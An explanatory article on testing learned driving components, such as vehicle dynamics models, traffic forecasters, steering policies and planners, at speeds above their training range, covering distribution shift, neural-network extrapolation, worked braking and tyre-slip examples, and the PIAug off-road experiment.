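# Testing learned driving components at speeds above their training range

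## What it means to test a driving component above its training speeds

Engineers now fit much of the software in automated vehicles to recorded or simulated driving instead of writing its rules by hand. A part made this way is called a *learned component*. It may predict how the car will respond to the throttle, forecast where other traffic is heading, or turn a camera image into a steering angle. How well it works depends on the driving it learned from, much of which was at city speeds.

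A higher-speed test measures how well a driving component works above the speeds it was trained on. The tester trains the component on slower driving, runs it on faster driving and compares the errors. Crashes are more dangerous at higher speeds because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 100 km/h has four times the energy it has at 50 km/h.

### The components and what goes into them

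A *vehicle dynamics model* predicts the car's own motion. In *PIAug*, Maheshwari, Wang and colleagues (2023) built one for an off-road vehicle. It predicts the vehicle's states over the next few seconds from its current position, orientation, velocity and steering angle, images and height maps of the ground, and a planned sequence of throttle and steering commands. A controller can then test many command sequences in software (2,048 at a time in *PIAug*) and act on the best. The hand-written alternative is the *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as two wheels that roll without slipping sideways. At speed v, with steering angle δ and wheelbase L, it predicts a turning rate of v·tan(δ)/L. *Adapting Generalist Vehicle Models for High-Speed MPC Across Terrains* (2026) notes that bicycle models are fast and easy to interpret, but that their simplified tyres limit their accuracy.

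A *traffic forecaster* predicts the paths of road users. In *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), the forecaster receives a map and the recent tracks of everyone in the scene, and it returns their future tracks. Testers usually score it by displacement error, the distance in metres between the forecast and the true position. Many forecasters produce six candidate futures, and only the closest one is scored.

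A *steering policy* maps camera images directly to a steering command. In *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023) trained one by behavioural cloning, fitting a neural network to reproduce an expert driver's steering for each image.

A *planner* decides what the car should do over the next few seconds. The planner in *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues, 2026) uses an overhead drawing of a 192 m by 192 m area that shows obstacles, drivable road, the car's route and places to stop. It returns 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, enough for 3.2 seconds of driving. Other planners start from raw camera images or return a path for a separate controller to follow.

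*Automatic emergency braking* has the narrowest function. Sensors supply the distance and closing speed of whatever is ahead, and the system brakes, warns the driver or does nothing. The learned part is often the detector that recognises cars and pedestrians, while hand-written rules determine when to brake.

### Inside and outside the training distribution

The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations in a component's training data. Ceresini and colleagues trained their planner on about 2.5 million simulated frames from the streets and roundabouts of Parma, with a mean speed of 6.36 m/s and a standard deviation of 3.71 m/s. An *in-distribution (ID) test* uses new cases from the same range, in this study 400 drives on the types of street that the training covered. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) test* uses cases that the training data did not cover, or hardly covered,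 in this study 100 drives on highway segments and unfamiliar city areas, with target speeds of up to 90 km/h (25 m/s). That top speed is about five standard deviations above the training mean, and a planner that has to act at such a speed is *extrapolating*, which means producing outputs for inputs beyond the range it learned from.

Testers normally report the two results side by side. *Fail2Drive* (2026), for instance, ran seven learned driving models in a simulator and found that their combined score was on average 16.3% lower on altered routes than on familiar ones.

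The *held-out shift* is the difference the tester chooses between training and test conditions. It can be speed alone, or it can be a road type, in which case other conditions change along with speed. A highway has gentler bends, fewer crossings and different traffic than a city street, so a highway test is *confounded*, meaning that the planner's score does not isolate the effect of speed.

Even when only speed differs between training and test, a model may do worse because it wasn't trained on fast driving or because fast driving is harder to predict. A *reference model*, which is a model of the same kind trained on the test conditions, helps separate these causes. Suppose a forecaster trained on slow traffic misses by 3 m on fast traffic. If a reference model trained on fast traffic also misses by 3 m, the error comes from the difficulty of the task. If the reference model misses by only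 1 m, the other 2 m come from the first forecaster's lack of training on fast traffic.

### What changes when the car goes faster

Some test conditions, such as the colour of the surrounding cars, leave the correct driving decision alone. Speed alters it, and not in proportion. A car that travels at speed v, starts to brake after a delay t and then decelerates at a constant rate a needs a stopping distance of

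v·t + v²/(2a).

In a bend of radius R it also needs a lateral acceleration of v²/R, which the tyres must supply. With t = 0.5 s, a = 7 m/s² and R = 200 m, the numbers are these:

| | 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking starts | 7.5 m | 15.0 m |
| Distance covered while braking | 16.1 m | 64.3 m |
| Total stopping distance | 23.6 m | 79.3 m |
| Lateral acceleration in the bend | 1.1 m/s² | 4.5 m/s² |

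Doubling the speed multiplies the stopping distance by 3.4 and the lateral acceleration by four. Braking and cornering also share the same tyre grip. If the tyres can supply 7 m/s² in total, the car in the bend has about 6.9 m/s² left for braking at 15 m/s, but only 5.4 m/s² at 30 m/s.

The problem is worse for heavy vehicles, which need more distance to stop. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fully loaded truck travelling at 120 km/h needs over 150 to 200 m. At that speed, a sensor range of 80 m gives about 2.4 seconds of foresight, and 100 m gives 3.0 seconds. A car travelling at 15 m/s would have more than six seconds with the same 100 m range.

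For a learned component, these changes take two forms. Under *input shift*, the inputs look different from those in training. At high speed, successive camera frames differ more, motion blur increases, and a speed reading may have a value absent from the training data. Under *task shift*, the same input requires a different output. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a camera 5 m before a turn. The image is nearly the same at any speed, but a fast driver must already be steering, because the car keeps moving while the command takes effect, while a slow driver can wait. A policy that receives only this image cannot determine which output is correct. Tampuu and colleagues demonstrated this failure with miniature cars.

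Giving the policy its speed as an extra input removes that ambiguity because the two situations now look different. The task shift disappears, but a speed above the training range becomes an unfamiliar input. This applies to the Parma planner, whose overhead drawing encodes the car's own speed and the speed limit as pixel values.

### Open loop and closed loop

In an *open-loop test*, the tester scores the component's outputs but does not use them to control the vehicle. For example, the tester feeds a steering policy recorded images and compares its angles with the human driver's. In a *closed-loop test*, the component controls the vehicle, so its errors affect the inputs it receives next. The simulator of Ceresini and colleagues repeats this loop twenty times a second. It redraws the overhead view, the planner issues its 64 commands, the car carries out only the first, and the other vehicles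 react. Dynamics models and forecasters do not drive by themselves, so they mostly get open-loop tests. Testing either one in a closed loop requires placing it inside a system that drives.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark that scores a four-second plan from a recorded moment, four leading driving models planned 86–95% of turns successfully under a strict rule. In closed loop, the same models passed 9–68% under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and the simulator.

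Open-loop scores differ in how well they predict closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results and found no significant relation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score across seven planners (rank correlation −0.36). A newer score that accounts for collisions, leaving the road and progress correlated much more strongly, at 0.90 across eight planners. Both samples are small, but displacement error has another weakness that bears directly on speed. The paper cites earlier work in which a simple network, given only the car's own speed and acceleration, matched the best open-loop results on a standard dataset.

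Part of the disagreement arises because open-loop scoring leaves out the reactions of other traffic and the details of the controller, according to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). The paper adds that open-loop scores often penalise a valid manoeuvre because the human driver chose a different one. The rest of the disagreement comes from errors that compound.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the classic bound for a policy that picks the wrong action with probability ε at each step in situations the expert visited. If the policy stayed in those situations for T steps, it would make Tε mistakes on average. But one mistake can carry the car into situations missing from the training data, where in the worst case the policy errs at every remaining step. An early mistake can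 therefore lead to errors at nearly all T steps, so the expected total can grow as T²ε. For a policy that acts ten times a second for ten seconds and errs once in a thousand steps, the first formula gives 0.1 mistakes and the second gives 10.

The worst case is even more severe for continuous actions such as steering angles. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that in some control systems the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system itself damps out disturbances. They also proved that plain imitation works, with limited compounding of errors, if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out.

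Errors on real roads are often smaller than these bounds allow. Gao and colleagues observed that a car drifting on a straight road is usually steered back. Recovery is less reliable at junctions. One of their models produced plans that strayed more than a metre from the human driver's path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from positions on that path, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself. Rotating the car by 4° at the junction entry made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed.

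Higher speed leaves less time to recover. A car that points 2° away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways about half a metre in one second at 15 m/s, and about one metre at 30 m/s.

### Cutting the data by speed

Navarro and colleagues build a test from existing recordings with a function that assigns each scenario a value and a rule that withholds the scenarios at one end of the scale from training. For a speed split, the value is a speed, and one might set a threshold of 20 m/s, train on everything below it and test on everything above.

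As a control, each model was also trained on a random split of the same recordings. With that split, errors changed by less than 1% on average between familiar and withheld scenarios. When unusual road layouts were withheld instead, the average error at the end of the forecast rose by 13%. One of the withheld layouts was a straight, high-speed corridor, so splitting scenarios by road shape alone can also split them partly by speed.

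The split between training data and the in-distribution (ID) test should keep each continuous stretch of driving in one set. Frames recorded 50 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so if they are divided between the two sets, the ID error will be too low and the increase in error at higher speeds will look too large.

The tester must also choose whether to split recordings by *initial speed*, the speed at the start, or *mean speed*, the average over the whole recording. Maheshwari and colleagues used mean speed, counting up to 3 m/s as low, 3–5 m/s as medium and 5–7 m/s as high, and trained only on the low group. The two measures can classify the same drive differently. One of their recordings starts at 4.7 m/s and averages 3.5 m/s, so a threshold at 4 m/s would make it fast by initial speed and slow by mean speed. The problem is worst for emergency stops. A car that brakes evenly from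 30 m/s to a standstill has a mean speed of 15 m/s, so a split on mean speed would group it with a car cruising through town at 15 m/s.

In a simulator, the tester can set a *target speed* and hold everything else constant. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate driving video, compares runs at 20, 54, 72 and 108 km/h with the same car on the same wet stone road. But traffic or a bend may keep the car well below the target speed, so the results should also include the speed it actually reached.

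Speed limits are the easiest way to separate slow driving from fast when the map already contains them, as in the dataset from *Beyond Features* (Demmler, Häringer and colleagues, 2025), recorded in Germany and the United States. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) similarly groups its recordings by route type, with a highway subset whose limits go up to 110 km/h. Both methods classify the road rather than the car's speed, so a car crawling through a motorway jam is counted as fast.

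### Rare speeds and absent speeds

Data from fast driving are often missing because someone has to drive the car to collect them. Maheshwari and colleagues call fast off-road driving and aggressive turning "risky and tedious" to record. They gathered their test set to cover higher speeds, but they left out the fastest driving combined with the sharpest turning on flat ground to protect the driver.

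On public roads, the gap comes more from where researchers chose to record. According to Ghilotti and colleagues, the datasets behind most of the past decade's progress consist mainly of urban scenes and typically label objects only out to 70–100 m. Demmler and colleagues estimate that the top speed in Argoverse 2, a widely used forecasting dataset, is about 70 km/h, while their own recordings reach about 150 km/h. Some datasets include a lot of motorway driving. In the one behind *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), motorways account for about 36% of the data and urban roads for 52%. There is very little data above motorway speeds. *A2RL Vmax* (2026), itself a racing dataset, counts only one earlier dataset devoted to high-speed driving.

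Speeds that are rare in the training data call for a different remedy from speeds that are absent. If 1% of the frames are fast, a developer can show them to the model more often during training. The main danger is that nobody notices the problem, since an error five times larger on that 1% raises the overall average error by only 4%. If no frames are fast, the developer has to collect new data, simulate it or build some physics into the model. Testers should report which case applies, because "above the training speeds" can mean above the usual speeds or above every speed in the data.

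A test can fall outside the training data even if its speed does not exceed the training maximum. Tampuu and colleagues describe a policy trained at 50 km/h on straights and 25 km/h in turns. The data include no turns at 50 km/h, but a check on the range of speeds would not flag such a turn because the data include that speed on straights.

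## Why accuracy at trained speeds does not carry over to higher ones

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error on the training examples. If every example comes from driving below 15 m/s, training does not penalise a wrong output at 30 m/s. Two networks can have the same small error on slow driving and give very different outputs on fast driving, with no basis in the data for preferring either. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls the problem ill-posed without assumptions about how new cases relate to the training examples.

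A network's outputs above the training range still depend on its architecture and how it was trained. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied networks with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread. They proved that if such a network is infinitely wide and trained to convergence by gradient descent, its expected output stays bounded however far the input lies from the training data. They also proved that the architecture alone doesn't guarantee this, because some weight settings that fit the training data equally well produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere. The bound therefore depends on which weights gradient descent finds.

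### Straight lines beyond the data

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x). A network of ReLUs computes a function made of straight pieces. With one input and one hidden layer, each unit adds at most one corner, and training moves the corners to where the target function bends.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve units fitted to x² between −3 and 3. Raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 increased the number of corners in use only from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052 because the corners were better placed. There are no data beyond the last corner to place another one, so the last straight piece continues indefinitely.

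Any finite ReLU network must therefore become straight eventually. How soon it does so is a harder question, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, answered for a simplified case. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared error in the *neural tangent kernel regime*. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scaling, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that mathematicians can analyse exactly. Pick any direction u from the origin and move outwards to the point t·u. As t grows,

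f((t + h)u) − f(tu) → β·h for every h > 0,

where the slope β is a constant that depends on the training data and the direction. To bring the network's slope within ε of β, t needs to grow only in proportion to 1/ε.

Real networks have finite width and are trained in finite steps, so Xu and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, in over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they drew 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training range outwards. On the non-linear targets, more than 96% of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. That threshold is meaningful but not very strict, since a straight line fitted to x² from x = 1 to x = 11 has an R² of about 0.96.

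*Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extended the theorem to fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, so adding layers does not remove the problem.

The theorem covers lines through the origin, but raising only the speed input traces a line that may not pass through it. This makes little difference in practice, because any straight line crosses only finitely many of a finite ReLU network's linear pieces, so the output still becomes linear in speed at high enough speeds.

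### Fitting a parabola

A simple demonstration comes from *Extrapolating from neural network models* (Pastore and Carnini, 2020), a nuclear physics paper on how far one can trust networks that predict the masses of unmeasured nuclei. Pastore and Carnini first generated 100 points of y = x² between 0 and 1 and trained a network with a single layer of eight ReLUs on 80 of them. The mean squared error on those points was about 5·10⁻⁵, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.007, and it was very similar on the 20 held-out points. The network would have easily passed an ordinary in-distribution test. Between 1 and 2, however, its output followed a straight line while the parabola curved away from it. For scale, the tangent to x² at x = 1 reaches only 3 at x = 2, where the true value is 4.

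Pastore and Carnini also tested whether the network's error bars revealed the problem. They trained 100 networks on different random subsets of the data and used the band containing 68% of the predictions as the error bars. The band widened beyond x = 1, as it should, but contained the true parabola only up to about x = 1.25. Randomly switching off one neuron at a time gave nearly the same result. Networks of the same design tend to extrapolate in the same way, so their predictions can be similar and still be wrong.

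Other activation functions fail differently. Rocha and colleagues fitted x² between −3 and 3 with 64 units of three kinds and tested the networks out to ±6:

- The ReLU network continued roughly along the tangent 6x − 9, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 36.
- The sigmoid network flattened out, because each sigmoid unit approaches a constant for large inputs. Its two ends levelled off near 20 and 23.
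- The network of GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in transformers, grew along a straight line at both ends. It followed the parabola more closely than the other two up to ±6, but at x = 200 it returned about 1,100 where the true value is 40,000.

*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (Belcak and Wattenhofer, 2022) describes the same division between ReLU networks, which diverge outside the training range, and networks of tanh units, which also saturate and tend towards a constant. Layer normalisation has a similar effect. In small experiments by Ziomek and colleagues, ordinary ReLU networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while networks with one normalised layer soon levelled off. This stable output can still be wrong if the true value keeps rising.

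Components that take camera images may behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks with high-dimensional inputs, mostly images, on eight datasets. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs often drifted towards the constant that minimises average training loss, which for squared error is the average of the training outputs. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, which left the network's fixed bias terms to determine the output. A steering policy that behaved this way would drift towards its average steering angle, which on most roads is close to straight ahead.

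Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with the straight-line results by arguing that those results apply only to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. They add that a drift to a constant may be the more dangerous failure, since a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an extreme one.

Learned components that use decision trees instead of neural networks return a constant beyond the last value at which they split the data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) includes a test that closely resembles a speed split for cars. Models were trained to predict the water resistance of yacht hulls at low speeds relative to hull length, then tested at higher speeds, where resistance rises steeply. The median error across 11 methods was 70 times larger than at speeds within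 the training range. The 95% intervals from the tree-based methods never contained the true value.

### A worked example: braking distance

The following example is an idealisation. A network learns the braking distance of a car that decelerates at a constant rate a, and it learns it perfectly for all speeds up to v₀:

d(v) = v²/(2a).

Above v₀ the network continues along the tangent. The slope of d at v₀ is v₀/a, so the prediction is

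p(v) = v₀²/(2a) + (v₀/a)(v − v₀) = (2v₀v − v₀²)/(2a).

The prediction falls short of the true distance by

d(v) − p(v) = (v² − 2v₀v + v₀²)/(2a) = (v − v₀)²/(2a).

Now suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and starts to brake when the obstacle is exactly p(v) away. A car that brakes at rate a over a distance s loses 2as from the square of its speed. Its speed w at the obstacle therefore satisfies

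w² = v² − 2a·p(v) = v² − 2v₀v + v₀² = (v − v₀)².

The distance the car lacks is what it would need to stop from v − v₀, so it hits the obstacle at exactly that speed.

With v₀ = 15 m/s, v = 30 m/s and a = 7 m/s², the network predicts a braking distance of 48.2 m, 25% less than the true 64.3 m. A car that starts braking 48.2 m from an obstacle hits it at 15 m/s (54 km/h), half its initial speed. Braking removes kinetic energy in proportion to distance, so a quarter of the energy remains at impact, and because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, half the speed remains.

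The deceleration a cancels out of the result, so better brakes would not reduce the impact speed if the network had learned from a car with those brakes. Repeating the prediction as the car slows would not help either, since the car is already braking as hard as it can. The error is also always a dangerous underestimate, because the tangent to an upward-curving function lies below the curve.

Just above the training range, at 16 m/s, the prediction is only 7 cm short, but at 20 m/s it is 1.8 m short. A test that goes only slightly beyond the trained speeds could easily miss the problem.

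The other kinds of extrapolation would do worse here. The table compares them for the same car at 30 m/s. The training average is calculated as if training speeds were spread evenly between 0 and 15 m/s.

| Output above 15 m/s | Predicted braking distance | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Continues along the tangent | 48.2 m | 15.0 m/s |
| Stays at its value for 15 m/s | 16.1 m | 26.0 m/s |
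| Falls back to the training average | 5.4 m | 28.7 m/s |
| Follows the correct formula | 64.3 m | 0 m/s |

At much higher speeds, a real ReLU network would usually predict an even shorter distance than the tangent does, because its last linear piece approximates a stretch of the curve just below v₀, where the slope is lower.

### Why low-speed data cannot reveal high-speed error

Testers often have data whose mix of situations differs from the one they care about, and there is a standard correction for this. Let p(x) be the density of situation x in the available data, and q(x) its density in the conditions of interest. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) gives the identity, which it credits to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira:

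average error under q = average under p of [error × r(x)], where r(x) = q(x)/p(x).

Suppose that 1% of the frames in a test set are fast, but 20% will be on the car's future route. To match the route, each fast frame gets a weight of 20 and each slow one a weight of about 0.81. If the component's error is 3 m on fast frames and 0.5 m on slow ones, the unweighted average is 0.53 m, while the weighted average, which is correct for the future route, is 1.0 m.

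Reweighting assumes *covariate shift*, which *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and output the same. Task shift changes that relation. If a steering policy does not receive its own speed as an input, reweighting its images would therefore give the wrong answer even if the data included every speed.

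The identity holds only if p is above zero wherever q is, so the method fails when the data contain no fast frames. At 30 m/s, p is zero and q is not, so the ratio q/p is undefined. If the conditions of interest are all above the training range, q is zero at every available frame. Every weight is then zero, and the formula returns an average error of zero for any component, good or bad.

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods for attaching a 95% interval to predictions on five engineering datasets where the test range did not overlap the training range. Eleven always gave an interval, and on average their intervals contained the true value only 46% of the time. The twelfth reweighted its calibration data by an estimate of r(x) and could decline to answer. It declined on 98% of the test points, which Lawal and colleagues consider appropriate.

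The same problem affects the choice between models. Lawal and colleagues tuned each model on data from the training range. Across all seven of their datasets, validation improvements correlated with improvements on familiar test data (0.33) but barely with improvements on the most shifted data (0.04). A developer who picks the steering policy with the lowest error at 50 km/h has therefore learned little about which policy is best at 100 km/h.

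This argument rules out conclusions from the data alone, but assumptions about the function can still support conclusions about unseen speeds. *Into the danger zone* (2026) shows that for sufficiently smooth target functions, the error outside the training distribution also shrinks as training data increase, though more slowly than the error inside it. *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression* (2026) derives error bounds for a test range that does not overlap the training range. These bounds restrict the kind of model but require no correct answers from the test range. A tester who relies on such results has to argue that the assumptions hold for cars at high speed, which slow driving cannot confirm.

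### When extrapolation succeeds

A straight continuation is correct if the target is also straight. Rocha and colleagues' positive example is |x|, which consists of two straight pieces. A ReLU network trained on an interval that includes the corner extrapolates it with essentially no error. From cases like this, they conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data, and that accuracy on the training range is not enough.

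The criterion is stricter than most engineering needs. A planner trained at up to 15 m/s that must handle 16 m/s can tolerate a 7 cm error. But the criterion separates two requirements. The network must be able to represent the target, and the data must distinguish the target from the other functions the network can represent. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it trains on only three, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

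Xu and colleagues found that the directions covered by the training data matter even for linear targets. They proved that a two-layer ReLU network in the neural tangent kernel regime recovers a linear function if it has enough training data and the data cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, the errors were much larger when they held one input constant or kept some inputs positive during training. Driving data often have similar gaps, such as a lack of fast turns.

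Many driving quantities are linear in speed. A network that extrapolates linearly correctly predicts the distance covered before braking starts, v·t, where t is the reaction time. Its error in stopping distance comes only from the braking distance, v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration. In the kinematic bicycle model, the turning rate at a fixed steering angle is proportional to v, while the lateral acceleration in a given bend is proportional to v². The same network could therefore predict turning rate well at high speed but lateral acceleration badly.

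A developer can often make a curved target straight by changing the inputs. If the braking network receives s = v² instead of v, its target becomes s/(2a), a straight line through the origin, and continuing that line gives the correct 64.3 m at 30 m/s. When Pastore and Carnini gave the same eight-unit network both x and x² as inputs for their parabola, its predictions between 1 and 2 improved greatly. They warn that irrelevant extra inputs can make results worse.

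Xu and colleagues obtained a similar improvement on a harder physics problem, predicting the velocities of stars that attract one another. Their network extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances from raw masses, positions and velocities. It did better when they also supplied a term from the law of gravity, the mass of each neighbouring star times its relative position, divided by the cube of its distance. This term added no information, but it left the network with a nearly linear relation to learn.

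Designers can also build the right functional form into the architecture. Wu and colleagues studied polynomial networks, which multiply the outputs of their layers together and can therefore continue along a curve. They proved that a second-degree version recovers a quadratic function exactly, again in the neural tangent kernel regime and with suitably placed training points. However, the network's form has to match the target function closely. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not, because each additional layer raises the degree of the polynomial. Alternatively, a physics model can generate the missing high-speed examples, as in *PIAug* for off-road vehicles.

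All of these remedies depend on the physics staying the same at higher speeds. Suppose the brakes overheat in stops from 30 m/s and deliver only 6 m/s² instead of 7. The network that receives v² still predicts a stopping distance of 64.3 m, but the car now needs 75 m and hits the obstacle at 11.3 m/s. Data from below 15 m/s would not show the weaker braking.

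## Predicting the motion of the vehicle and of surrounding traffic at higher speeds

A car's tyres behave differently in a fast bend than in a slow one. The standard hand-written model of vehicle motion omits this difference, and a learned model captures it only if its data or equations include it. In forecasts of other traffic, the same small error in relative speed or direction leads to a larger error in position when vehicles move fast.

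### The bicycle model and tyre slip

In the kinematic bicycle model, both wheels roll exactly where they point, so geometry alone determines the path. With wheelbase L and steering angle δ, the car follows a circle of radius L/tan(δ) at any speed. If v is its speed, ψ its heading and (x, y) its position, then

dx/dt = v·cos(ψ), dy/dt = v·sin(ψ), dψ/dt = v·tan(δ)/L.

A computer predicts a trajectory by advancing these equations in small time steps. Maheshwari and colleagues added two more equations, because a controller commands a throttle and a steering target and cannot set v and δ directly. One gives acceleration as a weighted sum of throttle, drag, friction and gravity on a slope. In the other, the steering angle approaches its target at a rate proportional to the difference between them.

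The rolling assumption cannot be strictly true in a bend. A tyre produces the necessary sideways force only when it travels in a slightly different direction from the one it points in, and the angle between the two is the *slip angle*. Leaving out a small fitted offset, Arrafi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *DynSSM*, give the front slip angle as

α_f = δ − arctan((v_y + l_f·ω)/v_x).

Here v_x and v_y are the car's forward and sideways speeds, ω is its turning rate, and l_f is the distance from its centre of gravity to the front axle. The bicycle model sets all slip angles to zero. This is nearly correct in gentle driving, but sideways acceleration in a bend grows with the square of speed, and more sideways force requires more slip.

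The effect on steering follows from a relation in Piccinini, Mungiello and colleagues (2025), *Model-Structured Neural Networks to Control the Steering Dynamics of Autonomous Race Cars*. In a steady bend the car needs a steering angle of

δ = L/R + (α_f − α_r),

where α_r is the rear slip angle. The first term is the bicycle model's answer for small angles, and the bracket is what it leaves out.

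As an illustration, suppose a car with a 3 m wheelbase holds its steering angle at 0.015 radians, which in the bicycle model means a 200 m bend at every speed. Suppose also that the front slip angle exceeds the rear one by K = 0.002 radians for each m/s² of lateral acceleration. In a steady turn the radius is v/ω and the lateral acceleration is v·ω, so δ = Lω/v + Kvω. Solving for the turning rate gives

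ω = vδ/(L + Kv²).

| | 15 m/s | 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Turning rate in the bicycle model | 4.3° per second | 8.6° per second |
| Turning rate with slip | 3.7° per second | 5.4° per second |
| Sideways position error after 1 s | 7 cm | 84 cm |

The bicycle model overestimates the turning rate by 15% at the lower speed and by 60% at the higher one. The position error is more than eleven times as large at the higher speed because the heading error is larger and the car travels twice as far.

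This correction works only in moderate bends, since a tyre's grip has a limit. Arrafi and colleagues use a version of the Pacejka formula, a standard description of tyre force. In its basic form it is

F = D·sin(C·arctan(Bα − E(Bα − arctan(Bα)))),

where D is the peak force and B, C and E set the shape of the curve. With B = 10, C = 1.3 and E = 0, a slip angle of 1° gives 22% of the peak force and 8° gives 94%. A network that had learned only from slip angles up to 1° and continued in a straight line would predict 178% at 8°, which is more force than the tyre can supply. In its predictions the car would hold bends in which a real car slides.

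### Training below 3 m/s and testing up to 7 m/s

The *PIAug* experiment of Maheshwari and colleagues was an early direct test of a learned vehicle model above its training speeds, using a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle. The slow training data (up to 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h) came from TartanDrive, a public off-road dataset, and the test data came from new recordings with a balanced mix of speeds. Even the fastest test runs averaged no more than 25 km/h, though they were on rough ground.

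They compared three versions of the same network. All minimised a loss of the form

total loss = L_D + λ·L_P.

L_D is the mean squared difference between the network's predicted states and the recorded ones. L_P is the mean squared difference between the network's predictions and those of the bicycle model, and λ is the weight on L_P.

- The plain network had λ = 0 and learned from the recordings alone.
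- The physics-loss network also had to stay close to the bicycle model, but only on the same slow recordings.
- The augmented network computed L_P on invented fast driving.

Maheshwari and colleagues created fast examples from slow recordings by multiplying all components of the vehicle's initial linear and angular velocity by one random factor between 2.5 and 4. A drive that began at 2 m/s became one that began at 5 to 8 m/s. Scaling both velocities together makes sense because turning rate is roughly proportional to speed. They kept the recorded throttle and steering commands, camera image and terrain maps, and used the bicycle model to calculate the resulting motion. They rejected the simpler method of adding random disturbances to the data because disturbances large enough to reach high speeds could produce motions that no vehicle can perform.

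The plain network's accuracy fell quickly as test speeds moved away from the training range. Adding the physics loss on slow data helped only a little, while the augmented network did best at both 3–5 m/s and 5–7 m/s. The two physics-trained networks differ only in where they had to agree with the bicycle model, which supports the conclusion that the augmented network did better because of the invented fast examples. The plain network and the one with the physics loss only on slow data had such large errors that Maheshwari and colleagues left them out of all further comparisons.

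The most quoted result is that the augmented network's position error was up to 67% lower than that of the bicycle model, which had supplied the network's high-speed training examples. The largest improvement came on flat ground at 5–7 m/s, with average turning rates between 0.05 and 0.12 radians per second. The network probably did better because it had learned from real low-speed driving how the vehicle's motion differs from the bicycle model's predictions, and some of this knowledge still applied at higher speeds.

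The turning in that group was mild. Multiplying its speeds by its turning rates gives lateral accelerations of roughly 0.25 to 0.84 m/s², less than a car needs in a bend of 200 m radius at 15 m/s. Tyre slip should matter most in fast, sharp turns. The flat-ground tests omit these for the driver's safety, so they do not show how the network would perform in the hardest case.

The test data were collected separately, so they could differ from TartanDrive in terrain or vehicle condition as well as in speed. These differences could explain part of the plain network's decline, but they cannot easily explain the gap between the networks, which all predicted the same test drives. The comparison also lacks a reference model trained on real fast driving.

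The test speeds were entirely out of distribution for the plain network, but for the augmented network they were new only relative to its real data, because its training set also included many examples at such speeds, with labels from the bicycle model. The experiment therefore shows that approximate physics can fill a gap in the recordings, but not that a network can extrapolate to higher speeds by itself. The method is also limited with images. Changing the speed paired with a photograph from 2 m/s to 6 m/s leaves the photograph the same, and Maheshwari and colleagues say that physics models offer no easy way to transfer images to a very different environment.

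### The figure-eight runs

Maheshwari and colleagues then tested the bicycle model and the augmented network separately inside the vehicle's controller. A person first drove a figure-eight course to record waypoints 10 m apart. The vehicle then repeated the course by itself at up to 5 m/s and had to pass within a set distance of each waypoint.

| Allowed distance | Model in the controller | Completed runs | Mean speed |
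|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | Bicycle model | 3 of 3 | 3.91 m/s |
| 4 m | Augmented network | 3 of 3 | 4.36 m/s |
| 1 m | Bicycle model | 0 of 3 | no completed run |
| 1 m | Augmented network | 3 of 3 | 3.47 m/s |

With the looser limit, the augmented network let the vehicle drive about 12% faster. Maheshwari and colleagues explain that when a controller's model is poor, the vehicle repeatedly ends up away from its predicted position, and the controller has to correct the path, which interrupts acceleration. With the tighter limit, the vehicle completed the course only with the augmented network.

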